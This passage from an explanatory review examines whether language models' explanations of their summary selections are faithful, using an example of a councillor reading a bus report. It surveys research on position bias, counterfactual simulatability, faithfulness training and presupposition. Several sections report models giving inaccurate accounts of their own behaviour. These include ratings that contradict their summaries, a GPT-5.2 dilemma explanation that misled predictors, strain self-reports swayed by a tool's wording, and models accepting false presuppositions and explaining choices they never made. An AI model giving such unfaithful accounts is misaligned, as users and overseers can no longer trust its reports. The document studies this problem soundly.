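The models had stable priorities. Even 10-word summaries of trials usually covered the focus of the study and the condition treated, while the study design and statistical significance mostly appeared only in summaries of 100 words or more. Only 26% of the abstracts mentioned adverse effects, but summaries of those abstracts covered them fairly consistently, so the models weren't simply keeping whatever is common in the genre. When the same model summarised the same document twice, its choices of claims agreed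 at about 0.80 for trials and 0.75 for the other documents, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models from one family agreed with each other no more reliably than with models from other families.

The researchers gave each model the list of questions and asked it to rate, from 1 to 5, how important it was for a summary to answer each one. They repeated this five times with the questions shuffled. They then compared the ratings with the model's own 200-word summaries and with the ratings of the 18 human experts. The table shows rank correlations for some of the models.

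| Model | Repeated ratings with each other | Ratings with the model's own summaries | Ratings with experts | Summaries with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Mixtral | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Average reported | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

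The researchers conclude that introspection doesn't give access to a model's notion of salience. Some of the mismatch between ratings and summaries is noise, because ratings that change from one run to the next can't match anything closely. A standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. GPT-4o's summaries gave almost the same ranking every time (reliability 0.98), and its ratings were less consistent (0.76), so its corrected correlation is 0.50 ÷ √(0.76 × 0.98), or about 0.58. Even perfectly steady ratings would therefore match its summaries only moderately.

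The last two columns are more surprising, because GPT-4o's ratings agreed with the experts twice as well as its summaries did. Across all models, the summaries' average correlation with the experts was 0.24, compared with 0.22 for a baseline that picked content at random. In one of the astrophysics examples, the model gave the question of what limitations a study notes a rating of 3.6 out of 5, with the rationale "Limitations are crucial for interpreting the study's reliability and potential biases". The summaries' coverage of limitations came to 1.1 on the same scale. The rationale is a decent justifying reason for including limitations, but anyone who took it as a description of the summaries would expect to find limitations in them.

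The study's prompt, however, asked what a good summary should contain, not what the model's own summaries contain. It told the model to imagine being an expert with a paper to summarise, and closely followed the instructions for the human raters. Even a model that could predict its own summaries perfectly might give a sensible answer that didn't match them. The question was also about kinds of information in a genre, whereas the councillor's is about one finding in one report. The scores also partly reflect how well information compresses. The average answer about a meeting contained 30 claims in 162 words, so a short summary could give the gist and still score badly. The study is good evidence that models' stated priorities differ from their practice, but weaker evidence that they couldn't describe their practice if asked directly.

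### Newer models

Models have improved greatly since then. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 on 120 web documents, each highlighted by at least 12 people for their own use. (Both authors work for Glasp, which makes a highlighting tool.) The models ranked each document's sentences by importance, and the researchers kept the top fifth. Readers tend to highlight early and long sentences, so the researchers compared each popular sentence with unmarked ones of similar length and position in the same document.

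GPT-5.4 kept 38.4% of the popular sentences and 19.9% of their matched neighbours, and Claude Opus 5 did slightly better. A single human reader, scored the same way, agreed with the other readers about as well as GPT-5.4 did. A word-counting method from 1958 achieved almost half of GPT-5.4's advantage, so some of what readers highlight is easy to find.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe note that this appears to contradict the weak match with humans in the earlier study, and they don't resolve the conflict. They suggest that highlighting may be easier to match than experts' ratings, and point out that the earlier comparison didn't control for position or length. They also mention that they asked for an explicit ranking, whereas the earlier study looked at summaries. I suspect this last difference explains much of the conflict, because a ranking is a statement about importance, and in the earlier study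 too the models' statements matched people better than their summaries did.

Their experiment doesn't compare a model's ranking with its own summaries, so the introspection result still rests on models from 2024 and earlier. Larger models did better than small ones on that introspection test, and current ones might do better still. In their experiment, rephrasing the ranking prompt could change the size of the effect by a factor of two, which is a reason not to rely heavily on a model's first answer about what matters.

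### Where a finding stands in the source

Where content appears in the source affects whether a model selects it, but a model giving a respectable-sounding reason for its selection would probably not mention this. According to *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), summaries of product reviews and news resembled the beginning of the source (average similarity 0.828 to 0.860, depending on the model and the texts) slightly more than the middle (0.822 to 0.842) or the end (0.820 to 0.840). The beginning led by at least 5% in only 4.0% to 7.6% of cases. The effect is small, and it doesn't show that position was the cause, because people often put important things first.

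An earlier study, *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023), tested whether summaries get worse when the important content comes later, judging importance by what reference summaries contain. For Flan-UL2, an older model, the correlation between quality and position averaged −0.128 over five collections of short texts, ranging from −0.296 for one set of news stories to +0.048 for Reddit posts. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites work by Chhabra and colleagues in which GPT-3.5-Turbo favoured early content fairly mildly, while some other models favoured it strongly, especially when the summary had to be very short.

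*Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) had models summarise long documents and extract the passages that supported their summaries. Every untuned model neglected the middle of the source. The reference summaries drew evenly on the whole source in all but one collection, so the middle did contain material worth including. Training on shuffled documents could reduce this bias, but it made the models' citations and evidence worse.

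*ARC* (2025) found a similar pattern in long legal cases, where the models favoured arguments near the beginning and the end but the reference summaries did not. In a second collection, the reference summaries followed much the same pattern as the models, so the bias would have done little harm there. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) notes that some researchers call the neglect of the middle the "middle curse". In a summary of a parliamentary debate, this bias would underrepresent people who spoke halfway through.

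If disabled passengers' complaints were in the middle of a long bus report, their position alone might have kept them out of the summary. The 2025 ratings could not have revealed this influence because the models were not working from a particular document, so nothing came first or last. An experimenter could detect it by moving a finding to another page, then checking whether the summary changes and whether the model's stated reason mentions position.

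### Testing an explanation by what it predicts

Nobody can directly compare a model's stated reason with its true one, so researchers test how well an explanation lets readers predict what the model does on other inputs, a property called counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model answers that dolphins swim "because all aquatic animals swim". A reader would expect it to answer that starfish swim too, and if it doesn't, the explanation has misled her. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tested this property on classification tasks and left summarisation for later, because an explanation such as "named entities are important" fits many different summaries.

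*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a rare test of whether a model's explanations of its summaries are faithful. It tests whether an explanation predicts a summary's content rather than its wording. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo summarise news stories and explain what the summary should include. They split each explanation into parts, such as "the key event" and "quotes", generated new stories containing all of these parts, and had people check how many appeared in the model's summaries of the new stories. On average, 81% appeared when the model explained itself before summarising and 89% when it explained itself afterwards. In a larger automatic test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3, the averages ranged from 66% to 93%, and all three models did better when they explained first. For explanations of medical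 suggestions, the human check gave averages of only 51% and 59%.

The summarisation figures are less impressive than they sound. The researchers told the model it would be heavily penalised if its explanation was too specific, so it gave explanations like "highlight the subject's key decision or action". Almost any competent news summary does that, and the researchers didn't measure how well people could have predicted the summaries without an explanation. The score also counts only what a summary includes, so copying out the whole story would score 100%. In the bus case, "include the key outcome" would pass easily without helping anyone guess which three of the other nine findings the summary also includes.

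Results were more encouraging in a side check where the researchers gave the model its earlier explanation along with the new story. The summaries then contained every part of the explanation, so models may be better at following a stated criterion than at reporting one.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, supplied the missing baseline, though not for summaries. A second model, the predictor, sees a model's answer to one case and predicts its answer to a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

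gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33%, because a third of the errors have gone. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. The tasks were yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon resign, and choices about whom a car should hit in an unavoidable accident.

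Every model's explanations helped the predictors guess its next answer, removing 11.0% to 36.5% of their errors and raising their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. But 15.1% of the smallest model's explanations, and roughly 6% to 9% of the leading models', led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run over four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that since the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

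They also replaced explanations with ones written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The original explanations produced a larger gain in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is some evidence against Sarkar's assumption that a model has no access to its earlier processing. But for GPT-5 models the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the unrelated model's, so any capable model that gave the same answer and could generate sensible reasons for it could have produced most of the gain.

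It's unclear how much of this applies to selecting content for a summary. The gain was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. Selection is perhaps more like the dilemmas, since competent people disagree about what belongs in a summary and there is no outcome to check the choice against. Mayne and colleagues say that extending the measure to free text is an open problem.

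Their predictors were models, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that people also predicted a model's answers more accurately, and with more confidence, when they had its explanations. How much the explanations helped depended on how the researchers had altered the questions, so a single score for an explanation's faithfulness partly reflects how it was tested.

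### Reports that shift with the wording

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested a different kind of self-report. He gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 a data-submission task without telling them it was impossible, and required them to rate their own strain from 1 to 7 at every step. They also had a tool that was described as clearing internal buffers and restoring a neutral state, but it had no effect on the task. After using it, the models reported 1.17 points less strain on average, although none of the experiment's 200 runs succeeded. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect. Most of the drop came from the description, and in two of the four models an explicit instruction to ignore such language didn't suppress the drop.

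These reports described a supposed internal state, not reasons for an output, and no summaries were involved. Szeider also allows that the wording could have changed some internal state that the reports described faithfully. Still, the result suggests that if a product's hidden instructions describe its summariser as "balanced and thorough", the model may explain its selections that way whether or not they are. An experimenter could test this by changing the description and comparing the model's explanations across runs in which it selected the same findings.

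In *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue that the usual ways of measuring faithfulness don't suit language models. The same input can produce different answers and explanations on different runs, and even removing a comma can change an answer. They are especially critical of tests that delete the words an explanation cites and check whether the answer changes. A model may still classify a text as positive after all the positive words are deleted, or respond strangely because the altered text looks unnatural.

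Their objections are strongest against deletion tests, and they set aside tests based on prediction in a footnote. Mayne and colleagues can answer several of these objections. They used real cases instead of ones with parts deleted, and reached the same conclusions with different prompts. They also estimated how far randomness limits the score. For one model, Qwen3-32B, even a perfect predictor could have achieved a gain of only 77.8%, but the measured gain was 35.6%, so most of the shortfall must have another cause. Randomness would be harder to dismiss with summaries, because two summaries of one document by the same model often differ in some of their claims. An experimenter who moves the ridership finding would need to run each version several times before attributing a change in the summary to the move.

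Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating a self-explanation as an argument for a person to evaluate, much as Sarkar does. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These positions fit different uses, although they look inconsistent. The councillor can weigh an argument for including ridership wherever it came from, but she needs a faithful explanation to work out what the summariser probably left out.

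### Training models to explain themselves

Training might help models that don't describe their behaviour well by default. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) tested two versions of Tulu-2, an older open model, on three tasks, including judging whether a short text is positive or negative. They removed each word in turn to find the one that most affected the model's answer, then trained the model to name that word. An explanation passed if removing the named word changed the answer. On the positive-or-negative task, the pass rate rose from 12.0% to 30.0% for the smaller version and from 14.0% to 25.5% for the larger one. On news topics, the smaller version's pass rate fell from 24.8% to 19.9%.

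The 30% pass rate is low partly because the test is strict: removing the most influential word often isn't enough to change an answer. Even the explanations the researchers constructed for training the smaller version passed only 34.2% of the time on the same task.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning to reward explanations that mentioned a phrase inserted into the question when it had changed the model's answer, and ignored it when it hadn't. In their example, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the researchers insert the word "secretly", the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention the secrecy.

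After training, the correlation between a phrase's influence and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, and reached 0.691 on tasks outside the training set. Simpler training on examples taught the models to identify which phrases had changed their answers, but they still failed to mention those phrases in their explanations, so detecting an influence and disclosing it appear to be separate skills. The training also transferred poorly between kinds of influence, so a model that had learned to disclose random phrases did not reliably disclose that it was following the user's opinion.

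Training a model to explain its behaviour may only teach it to recite a description of how it used to behave. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict how removing a cue, such as a hint in a multiple-choice question, would change its answer. They based the correct predictions on the model's behaviour before training. Training then changed that behaviour slightly, so some of these predictions became out of date. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit users and 63% for refusals of requests.

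This worked only if the training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original. Without that constraint, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. When the researchers copied internal activations from one run of the model into another, the changes that altered the answer tended to alter the explanation in the same direction (a correlation of 0.89). So after suitable training, a model's explanation can depend on some of the same processing as its answer.

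None of the three training experiments used summaries, but the last method would adapt well to them. Researchers could ask a summariser whether it would still include a finding if the finding were on the last page, then move the finding there, summarise the document again to get the correct answer, and train the model on that answer. This would address the councillor's question much more directly than asking for ratings of importance.

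### What the councillor may infer

For now she has an ordinary summariser and its claim that it picked ridership for its importance. How much this claim should change her mind depends on how often the model would make it if it weren't true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives this reason for 90% of the points it selects for their importance and for 80% of those it selects because of their position. If she first thought the two explanations equally likely, she should raise her estimate that importance was the reason from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If the model gave this reason for every point, she should not change her estimate.

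A more specific reason can tell a user more, because it can be tested and found wrong. For example, "I kept this because it affects 40,000 passengers, and I would have dropped it if it affected 400" makes a prediction that somebody can check by changing the number. Until it is checked, it is a hypothesis about the summariser. The results for classification suggest that such hypotheses help on average but are sometimes badly misleading.

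She may infer even less about what is missing, because the sentence is about a point that the summariser included. The summariser could have written the same sentence about ridership whether it weighed the disabled passengers' complaints and found them less important, or never gave them any weight because they were on page 30.

She would do better to state her criterion in advance, for example by asking for the findings that matter most to passengers with the fewest alternatives. The side check by Limpijankit and colleagues suggests that models follow such guidance well, at least when it is general and the texts are news stories. She can also reverse the order of the report's sections and ask for a second summary, which doesn't require her to read the report. If the complaints appear in the second summary, either their position or chance kept them out of the first. She should be able to tell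 which from a few more runs in each order.

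## What does an explanation of a selection take for granted?

The councillor could object to the explanation "I included the rise in ridership because it is the report's most important finding" by saying, "No, access for disabled passengers is more important." She would still be accepting that the report's findings have a single order of importance, and that whatever comes first in that order belongs in her summary. Neither assumption appears in the explanation.

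In linguistics, a presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted without asserting it. "The council stopped the night bus" asserts that the night bus no longer runs and presupposes that it used to. The usual test is to deny the sentence or turn it into a question, then check what is still taken for granted. "The council didn't stop the night bus" and "Did the council stop the night bus?" both presuppose that the bus was running. Words that introduce presuppositions are called triggers. "Stop" is one here, and so is "the", since "the night bus" normally presupposes that there is one. Other triggers include "again", "too" and verbs such as "realise", since people can only realise that fares went up if fares did go up.

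Speakers often presuppose things that their hearers don't yet know. If a colleague says, "Sorry, my daughter's bus was late," someone who didn't know he had a daughter will usually accept that he does and carry on. The philosopher David Lewis called this accommodation. It saves time, and in this case it is mostly harmless because people are rarely wrong about whether they have a daughter.

An implicature is something a hearer infers by assuming that the speaker is being cooperative. *What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026), a thesis on how AI systems might explain their predictions in conversation, draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's norms for cooperative speakers, who should be relevant and clear, say enough but not too much, and say only what they believe and have evidence for. If a clerk describes four findings and mentions no problems, the councillor will gather that there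 were no serious ones, because a cooperative clerk would have said so. The clerk can cancel this implicature by adding "but there were complaints too". It is harder for her to cancel something her sentence takes for granted, as in "the council stopped the night bus, but there never was one".

An argument with an unstated premise is called an enthymeme, and no particular word has to trigger the premise. One of Berman's examples is "Let's walk along Walnut Street. It's shorter." This makes sense only if the hearer assumes that shorter routes are better, and someone out for exercise might assume the opposite. Hearers supply the missing premise from what they already believe, so people who share it may not notice that it is missing.

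### Taking the ridership sentence apart

The ridership sentence contains examples of all of these.

| What the councillor is led to accept | How the sentence conveys it | A reply that would challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Ridership rose | "The rise in ridership" presupposes it | "Did it? Over what period?" |
| One finding is more important than all the others | "The report's most important finding" presupposes it | "Important to whom?" |
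| That finding is the rise in ridership | The sentence asserts it | "No, access is more important." |
| Judging it the most important led the summariser to include it | "Because" asserts it | "Would you have kept it if it had been on the last page?" |
| The summariser compared all ten findings | Implicature: a cooperative speaker has evidence for what it says | "Did you weigh up the other nine?" |
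| She needs whatever is most important in the report | Unstated premise | "I have to vote on extending the scheme. Does this help me?" |

The assumption that one finding is the most important passes both tests. "Is it the report's most important finding?" and "It isn't the report's most important finding" both leave open that the most important finding is a different one. But importance depends on the reader and the purpose, so there may be no single ranking. "The report's" suggests the purpose of whoever wrote the report, but doesn't specify it.

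The word "because" explicitly presents the summariser's judgement of importance as the cause of the inclusion. The councillor can dispute this claim directly, but she can't check it from the sentence, and models' reports about their own selections may be inaccurate.

The unstated premise is the reverse, since she can check it easily but nothing prompts her to. The argument runs:

1. The rise in ridership is the report's most important finding.
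2. This reader needs whatever is most important in the report. (Unstated)
3. So the rise in ridership belongs in her summary.

If the bus operator wrote the report to show that the trial had succeeded, the first premise might be true by the report's standards and the second false. The councillor knows what she has to vote on, so she can judge the second premise without reading the report.

A version that leaves every assumption open to challenge might read:

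> According to the report, ridership rose. I rank this above the other nine findings because I am assuming that you have to decide whether to extend the scheme, and that passenger numbers matter most to that decision. Someone who cared more about access could rank the complaints of disabled passengers first. My reasoning supports including the rise, but I can't confirm that it is what led me to include it.

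"The number of passengers isn't what matters most to my decision" is now a direct reply to something the summariser has said. The new version also replaces "it is the most important" with "I rank". Berman recommends a similar change for models that predict how patients will feel after surgery. "The model associates milder back pain with a better result" can be true even if "patients with milder back pain do better" is false. This can happen when two factors, such as the severity and duration of pain, are so closely related that the model gives one of them a misleading weight.

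The rewritten explanation takes five sentences to explain one finding out of four, which is a lot to read for somebody who wanted a summary. A designer could instead state the assumption about the reader once, at the top: "Selected for someone deciding whether to extend the scheme, with the number of passengers affected as the main consideration." Either version makes the assumptions easier to challenge, but readers may not challenge them.

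### Do people check what a sentence takes for granted?

People miss more falsehoods when the grammar of a sentence makes them seem less important. In *Evaluating information for truthfulness*, Baker and Wagner (1987) joined a well-known fact and a falsehood in a single sentence, and varied which came in the main clause. For example, the falsehood is in the subordinate clause of "Hieroglyphics, which is usually associated with the Russians, is a kind of picture writing".

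In the first experiment, 32 students listened to 64 sentences and called each one true or false. They caught an average of 16.00 out of 18 falsehoods in main clauses and 14.59 out of 18 in subordinate clauses. A general readiness to say "false" would have raised both scores, so it doesn't explain the gap.

In the second experiment, 63 students read 20 paragraphs at their own pace and underlined anything false. Baker and Wagner then quizzed them on the facts and corrected the scores for missing knowledge. Students who read sentences with a main and a subordinate clause caught 80% of the falsehoods in main clauses and 69% of those in subordinate clauses. Students who read the two facts joined by "and" caught 78% of the falsehoods that came first and 79% of those that came second, so position in the sentence wasn't the cause. When asked later what the paragraphs had said, students recognised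 the false statements about 90% of the time, whichever clause these had been in, so they had taken in what they read.

Subordinate clauses like these add information and don't strictly presuppose it, though Baker and Wagner regard the two as parallel. They also describe Hornby's experiment on presupposition itself. People saw a picture for a fraction of a second and judged sentences such as "It is the girl that is riding the bicycle", which presupposes that someone is riding a bicycle. They were more likely to miss the error when the picture showed a girl on a scooter than when it showed a boy on a bicycle.

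In *Presupposition, assertion, and epistemic vigilance across development* (Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues, 2026), adults and children aged 7 and 10 watched short videos and judged spoken sentences, some of which asserted a falsehood and some of which presupposed one. All three age groups accepted more of the falsehoods when the sentence presupposed them. The 10-year-olds were especially likely to do so when the false content belonged to the sentence's topic (what it was about) rather than its focus (the new point it made).

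These experiments measured whether people catch errors. Three others, with 283 German speakers in total, measured how persuasive people find a message. The first used "too" in advertisements for environmentally friendly products, and the second used "again" in advertisements for medicines. The third used statements by politicians and compared verbs such as "know", which presuppose that what follows is true, with verbs that don't. The researchers also varied whether the sentence before supported what the trigger presupposed. Participants rated each message on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much the trigger changed the ratings.

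| Trigger | Sentence before gave little or no support | Sentence before gave support |
|---|---|---|
| "Too" | +0.23 | −0.09 (not significant) |
| "Again" | +0.33 | −0.26 |
| Verbs such as "know" | +0.59 | +0.05 (not significant) |

So presuppositions were more persuasive when readers had to accommodate them. The councillor usually has to accommodate them, because she has little she can use to check what the explanation presupposes about the report. Participants who cared more about the subject were not reliably more susceptible, and the effects were modest for a seven-point scale. Participants rated the messages, but nobody measured whether they came to believe them or could tell true ones from false ones. If summaries worked the same way, a presupposition could raise acceptance of good and bad selections equally, as explanation A did in the example of the forty summaries.

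### More effort, but less checking?

Lombardi Vallauri (2021), in *Manipulative Shallow Processing Induced by Presuppositions and Topics*, explains why people would be less critical of what a sentence presupposes than of what it asserts. He argues that people become critical when they notice somebody trying to change their beliefs. An assertion makes this obvious, whereas hearers of a presupposition partly feel that they supplied the information themselves. He cites a study of about a million characters of text, in which wording that implicitly conveyed doubtful content made up 21% of political speeches and 0.08% of university lessons. This shows that people who want to persuade use such wording a great deal, but it isn't evidence that the wording works.

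Presuppositions often take no less effort to process than assertions, which suggests that people don't simply pay less attention to them. Lombardi Vallauri acknowledges that in recent measurements of brain activity, presuppositions took more effort to process than assertions. The German experiment on politicians' statements also tracked participants' eyes. They spent an average of 3.8 seconds on a sentence whose presupposition was new to them, compared with 2.6 seconds when the previous sentence had supported it.

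Lombardi Vallauri suggests that both findings could be right, because accommodating new content may use up attention that people would otherwise spend checking it. This is plausible for speech, where the next sentence arrives at once, but less convincing for reading. The students in Baker and Wagner's second experiment could reread as often as they liked and still missed more of the falsehoods in subordinate clauses. Those clauses weren't presuppositions, though, so the result doesn't rule out his explanation. A better test would put some readers under time pressure and see whether presupposed errors then became disproportionately hard to catch.

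The evidence on memory is mixed too. Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues (2025), in *Presupposition*, had people look for mistakes in presupposed content, both immediately and a week later. The presuppositions came from either definite descriptions, such as "the rise in ridership", or clauses about time, such as "after ridership rose". Putting the presupposed content in the focus of the sentence had no apparent effect on how well people recognised mistakes immediately. It did affect what they remembered, but only for definite descriptions.

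One experiment found the opposite of the usual pattern. Baker and Wagner report that Glenberg and colleagues gave people passages in which neighbouring sentences contradicted each other. For example, one sentence might describe fluctuations in political opinion and the next refer to "this" stability. People caught more contradictions when the second sentence presented its content as already given, probably because "this" made them look back for what it referred to. Similarly, an explanation that mentions "this rise" might help the councillor notice that the summary reported a fall, but it can't prompt her to look back at the full report because she never read it.

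No published experiment seems to have varied what an AI summariser's explanation presupposes and then measured how well people judge the selection, so applying these results to summarisers is an inference. Users might be more or less suspicious of a machine than of a person. Reputation may also work differently. A clerk has a reason to be careful, because she risks losing her colleagues' trust if she keeps taking false things for granted, but a summariser has no reputation of its own to protect. Its developer does have one, though errors will damage it only if users notice them.

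The experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could show users both well-selected and badly selected summaries, give half of the users the original kind of explanation and half the rewritten kind, and compare how well each group tells the good selections from the bad ones.

### Leaving a premise out without misleading people

People rarely state every premise when they explain something, and explanations that did so would be tiresome. Berman therefore asks when an AI system can leave out a premise and still give users a correct idea of how the system works.

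In one of Berman's examples, an imaginary bank adds up the digits of an applicant's annual income and grants the loan if the total is even. Someone who earns €31,000 gets the loan, because 3 + 1 = 4. The bank tells every applicant that it made the decision "on the basis of your income". This is true, but a rejected applicant on a low income will conclude that she earns too little. Berman calls the result an "illusion of explanatory grounding", in which people wrongly think they and the system have reached a shared understanding of the basis for a judgement. Similarly, a summariser that keeps whatever comes first could truthfully say that it included the rise in ridership "because of its prominence in the report". The councillor would probably take this to mean that the report's authors had stressed it.

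For some simple models, Berman can prove that users who fill in the missing premise in the natural way will be right. These are generalised linear models, which multiply each factor by a fixed weight, add up the results and convert the total into a prediction. One of them estimates the probability that a patient will be satisfied after spinal surgery. Each factor's contribution, compared with an average patient, is:

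contribution = weight × (patient's value − average value)

Suppose the average patient rates her back pain at 6 out of 10, this patient rates hers at 4, and the weight is −0.1 (an invented figure). The contribution is −0.1 × (4 − 6) = +0.2, so the system lists "relatively mild back pain" as a point in favour. The surgeon will naturally assume that the model associates milder pain with a higher chance of satisfaction, and this must be correct. Because the patient's pain is below average, the difference in brackets is negative, so the contribution can be positive only if the weight is negative too. A negative weight means that less pain raises the prediction, whatever the patient's other characteristics.

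The wording of an explanation matters as much as the mathematics. If the system had listed only "back pain: 4", the surgeon couldn't have told whether the model treated 4 as high or low. Berman describes a real system with a similar fault, which the Swedish public employment service introduced in 2020 to help decide who gets support. It listed ten factors that had influenced an assessment, such as the jobseeker's city and length of unemployment, but not how each had affected it. One caseworker said it was sometimes impossible to understand what had decided the outcome.

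Four orthopaedic surgeons tried Berman's explanations. One wrote an explanation for an imagined patient in his own words, and it was consistent with how the model worked. Another asked whether the relation between age and satisfaction was really "a curve rather than linear", and when Berman checked the data he found a slight curve, with satisfaction peaking at around 35. The explanation had made one of the model's assumptions clear enough for an expert to question it. The councillor needs the same from a summariser. But four surgeons is a very small sample, and the workshop didn't measure whether they relied on the right predictions.

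The proof works only because each factor has a fixed weight that doesn't depend on the others. In a more complex model, milder pain might raise the prediction for most patients and lower it for some. Berman says that nobody can generally give such guarantees for opaque models, and the language models behind summarisers are opaque. If the explanation for keeping a finding is "because it affects relatively many passengers", the councillor will assume, without proof, that affecting more passengers always makes a finding more likely to be kept.

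A developer could restore part of the guarantee by separating the selection from the writing. A simple linear formula would score each finding on, say, the number of passengers affected and the cost to the council, and a language model would write up the four highest-scoring findings. The councillor could then rely on "relatively many passengers" as a description of how the formula treats passenger numbers. But something would still have to extract those numbers from the report, and a formula with two or three factors might choose badly even if its explanations were faultless.

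### When the question takes something for granted

The councillor's questions contain assumptions too. "Why did you include this?" presupposes that the summariser included the finding, which is true, and that there was a reason. "You" also suggests that the summariser made the choice itself. If the finding was there because of a developer's instruction or random sampling, a good answer would begin by correcting whichever assumption was wrong.

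The wording of a question can also lead people to report things they didn't see. Baker and Wagner describe an experiment by Loftus and Zanni, who showed people a film of a car accident with no broken headlight in it. People were more likely to say they had seen one when asked about "the broken headlight" than when asked about "a broken headlight".

Berman and Howes (2026), in *Informing Design and Research Concerning Conversationally Explainable AI Systems*, studied how people deal with such questions when they explain an AI's output. They collected 35 online chats in which one person explained what a statistical model had inferred about the other's personality from their taste in music. One participant, whose score was below the middle of the scale, asked why they were neurotic, and the explainer replied, "no, minus 1.2". Another mentioned listening to a lot of heavy metal and asked whether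 loud, fast music was linked to their score, and the explainer pointed out that they seemed to prefer slower and quieter music. A third asked why the explainer thought they were disagreeable. The explainer said they didn't know, and attributed the judgement to "the results" rather than to themselves.

These exchanges show that correcting a question can be part of explaining. They are only a few exchanges from 35 chats, of which only 13 discussed reasons for the model's predictions, so they don't show how often people correct each other. Berman and Howes cite a review that found that none of 15 conversational systems for explaining AI could identify and correct a false assumption in a user's request. Those systems mostly explain predictions, not summaries.

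General-purpose language models can reject false presuppositions, but not reliably. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), the best of three models, a version of GPT, rejected 84.08% of them. A Llama model accepted 50.03% and a Mistral model 91.51%. These models are old, and newer ones may well do better. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) examines whether models that reason at length before answering handle questions with presuppositions better, which earlier research had left unclear. It also cites work on health questions in which models agreed with users' claims more often when the question presupposed those claims more strongly, even if the claims were false.

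A model that accepts a false assumption in a question about its summary will explain a choice it never made. The councillor can test for this without reading the report. If she searches it for "noise" and related words and finds nothing, she can ask, "Why did you leave out the finding about noise?" The right answer is that the report has no such finding, though giving that answer wouldn't prove that the summariser's other explanations are faithful. But if the summariser replies that noise affected too few passengers to include, it has done what most people did in the choice-blindness experiments, and she has good reason to doubt what it told her about ridership.

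## Do stated reasons help people tell good output from bad?

The ridership sentence may well make the councillor trust the summary more. This helps her only if the sentence would have raised her trust less in a badly selected summary. An experimenter could test this by varying the reasons stated in a mix of well-selected and badly selected summaries, and recording how often people accept each kind.

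Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether an AI summariser's stated reasons help people tell good summaries from bad ones. But users interviewed for *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization* (2022) wanted to know why an imagined tool had included certain information, and whether its summaries contained hidden presuppositions.

The closest match is *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), a small experiment in which 21 crowd workers compared pairs of short answers written from retrieved documents. One answer in each pair drew on relevant passages that covered the question well, while the other drew on passages about a single aspect of it or on no passages. The workers said which answer they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with notes attached. Depending on the question, the notes described where each answer came from, whether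 its individual claims had sources, or how much of the topic it covered. Workers favoured the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 of 300 with them.

That is a large improvement, and a third of the comparisons concerned coverage, which is close to content selection. But the notes accurately described weaknesses that the researchers had deliberately built into the worse answers, rather than giving reasons for including content. A note that an answer "may miss important points" makes it fairly obvious which answer to distrust. A real summariser that could detect that it had left out an important finding could have included it. Even with the notes, workers chose the better answer only slightly more than half the time, and some said they preferred the other because it was clearer or more practical.

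The missing experiment would also have to measure behaviour, not rely only on a questionnaire about trust, because people can misjudge how much a summary affects them. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026) were sceptical of AI summaries and said they would side with user reviews if the two conflicted. Yet the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants said they were.

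The other experiments concern reasons for answers, recommendations and ratings, so they apply to content selection only by analogy. They can still show whether a reason helps because of the information it contains or merely because one is given.

### Reasons that give no information

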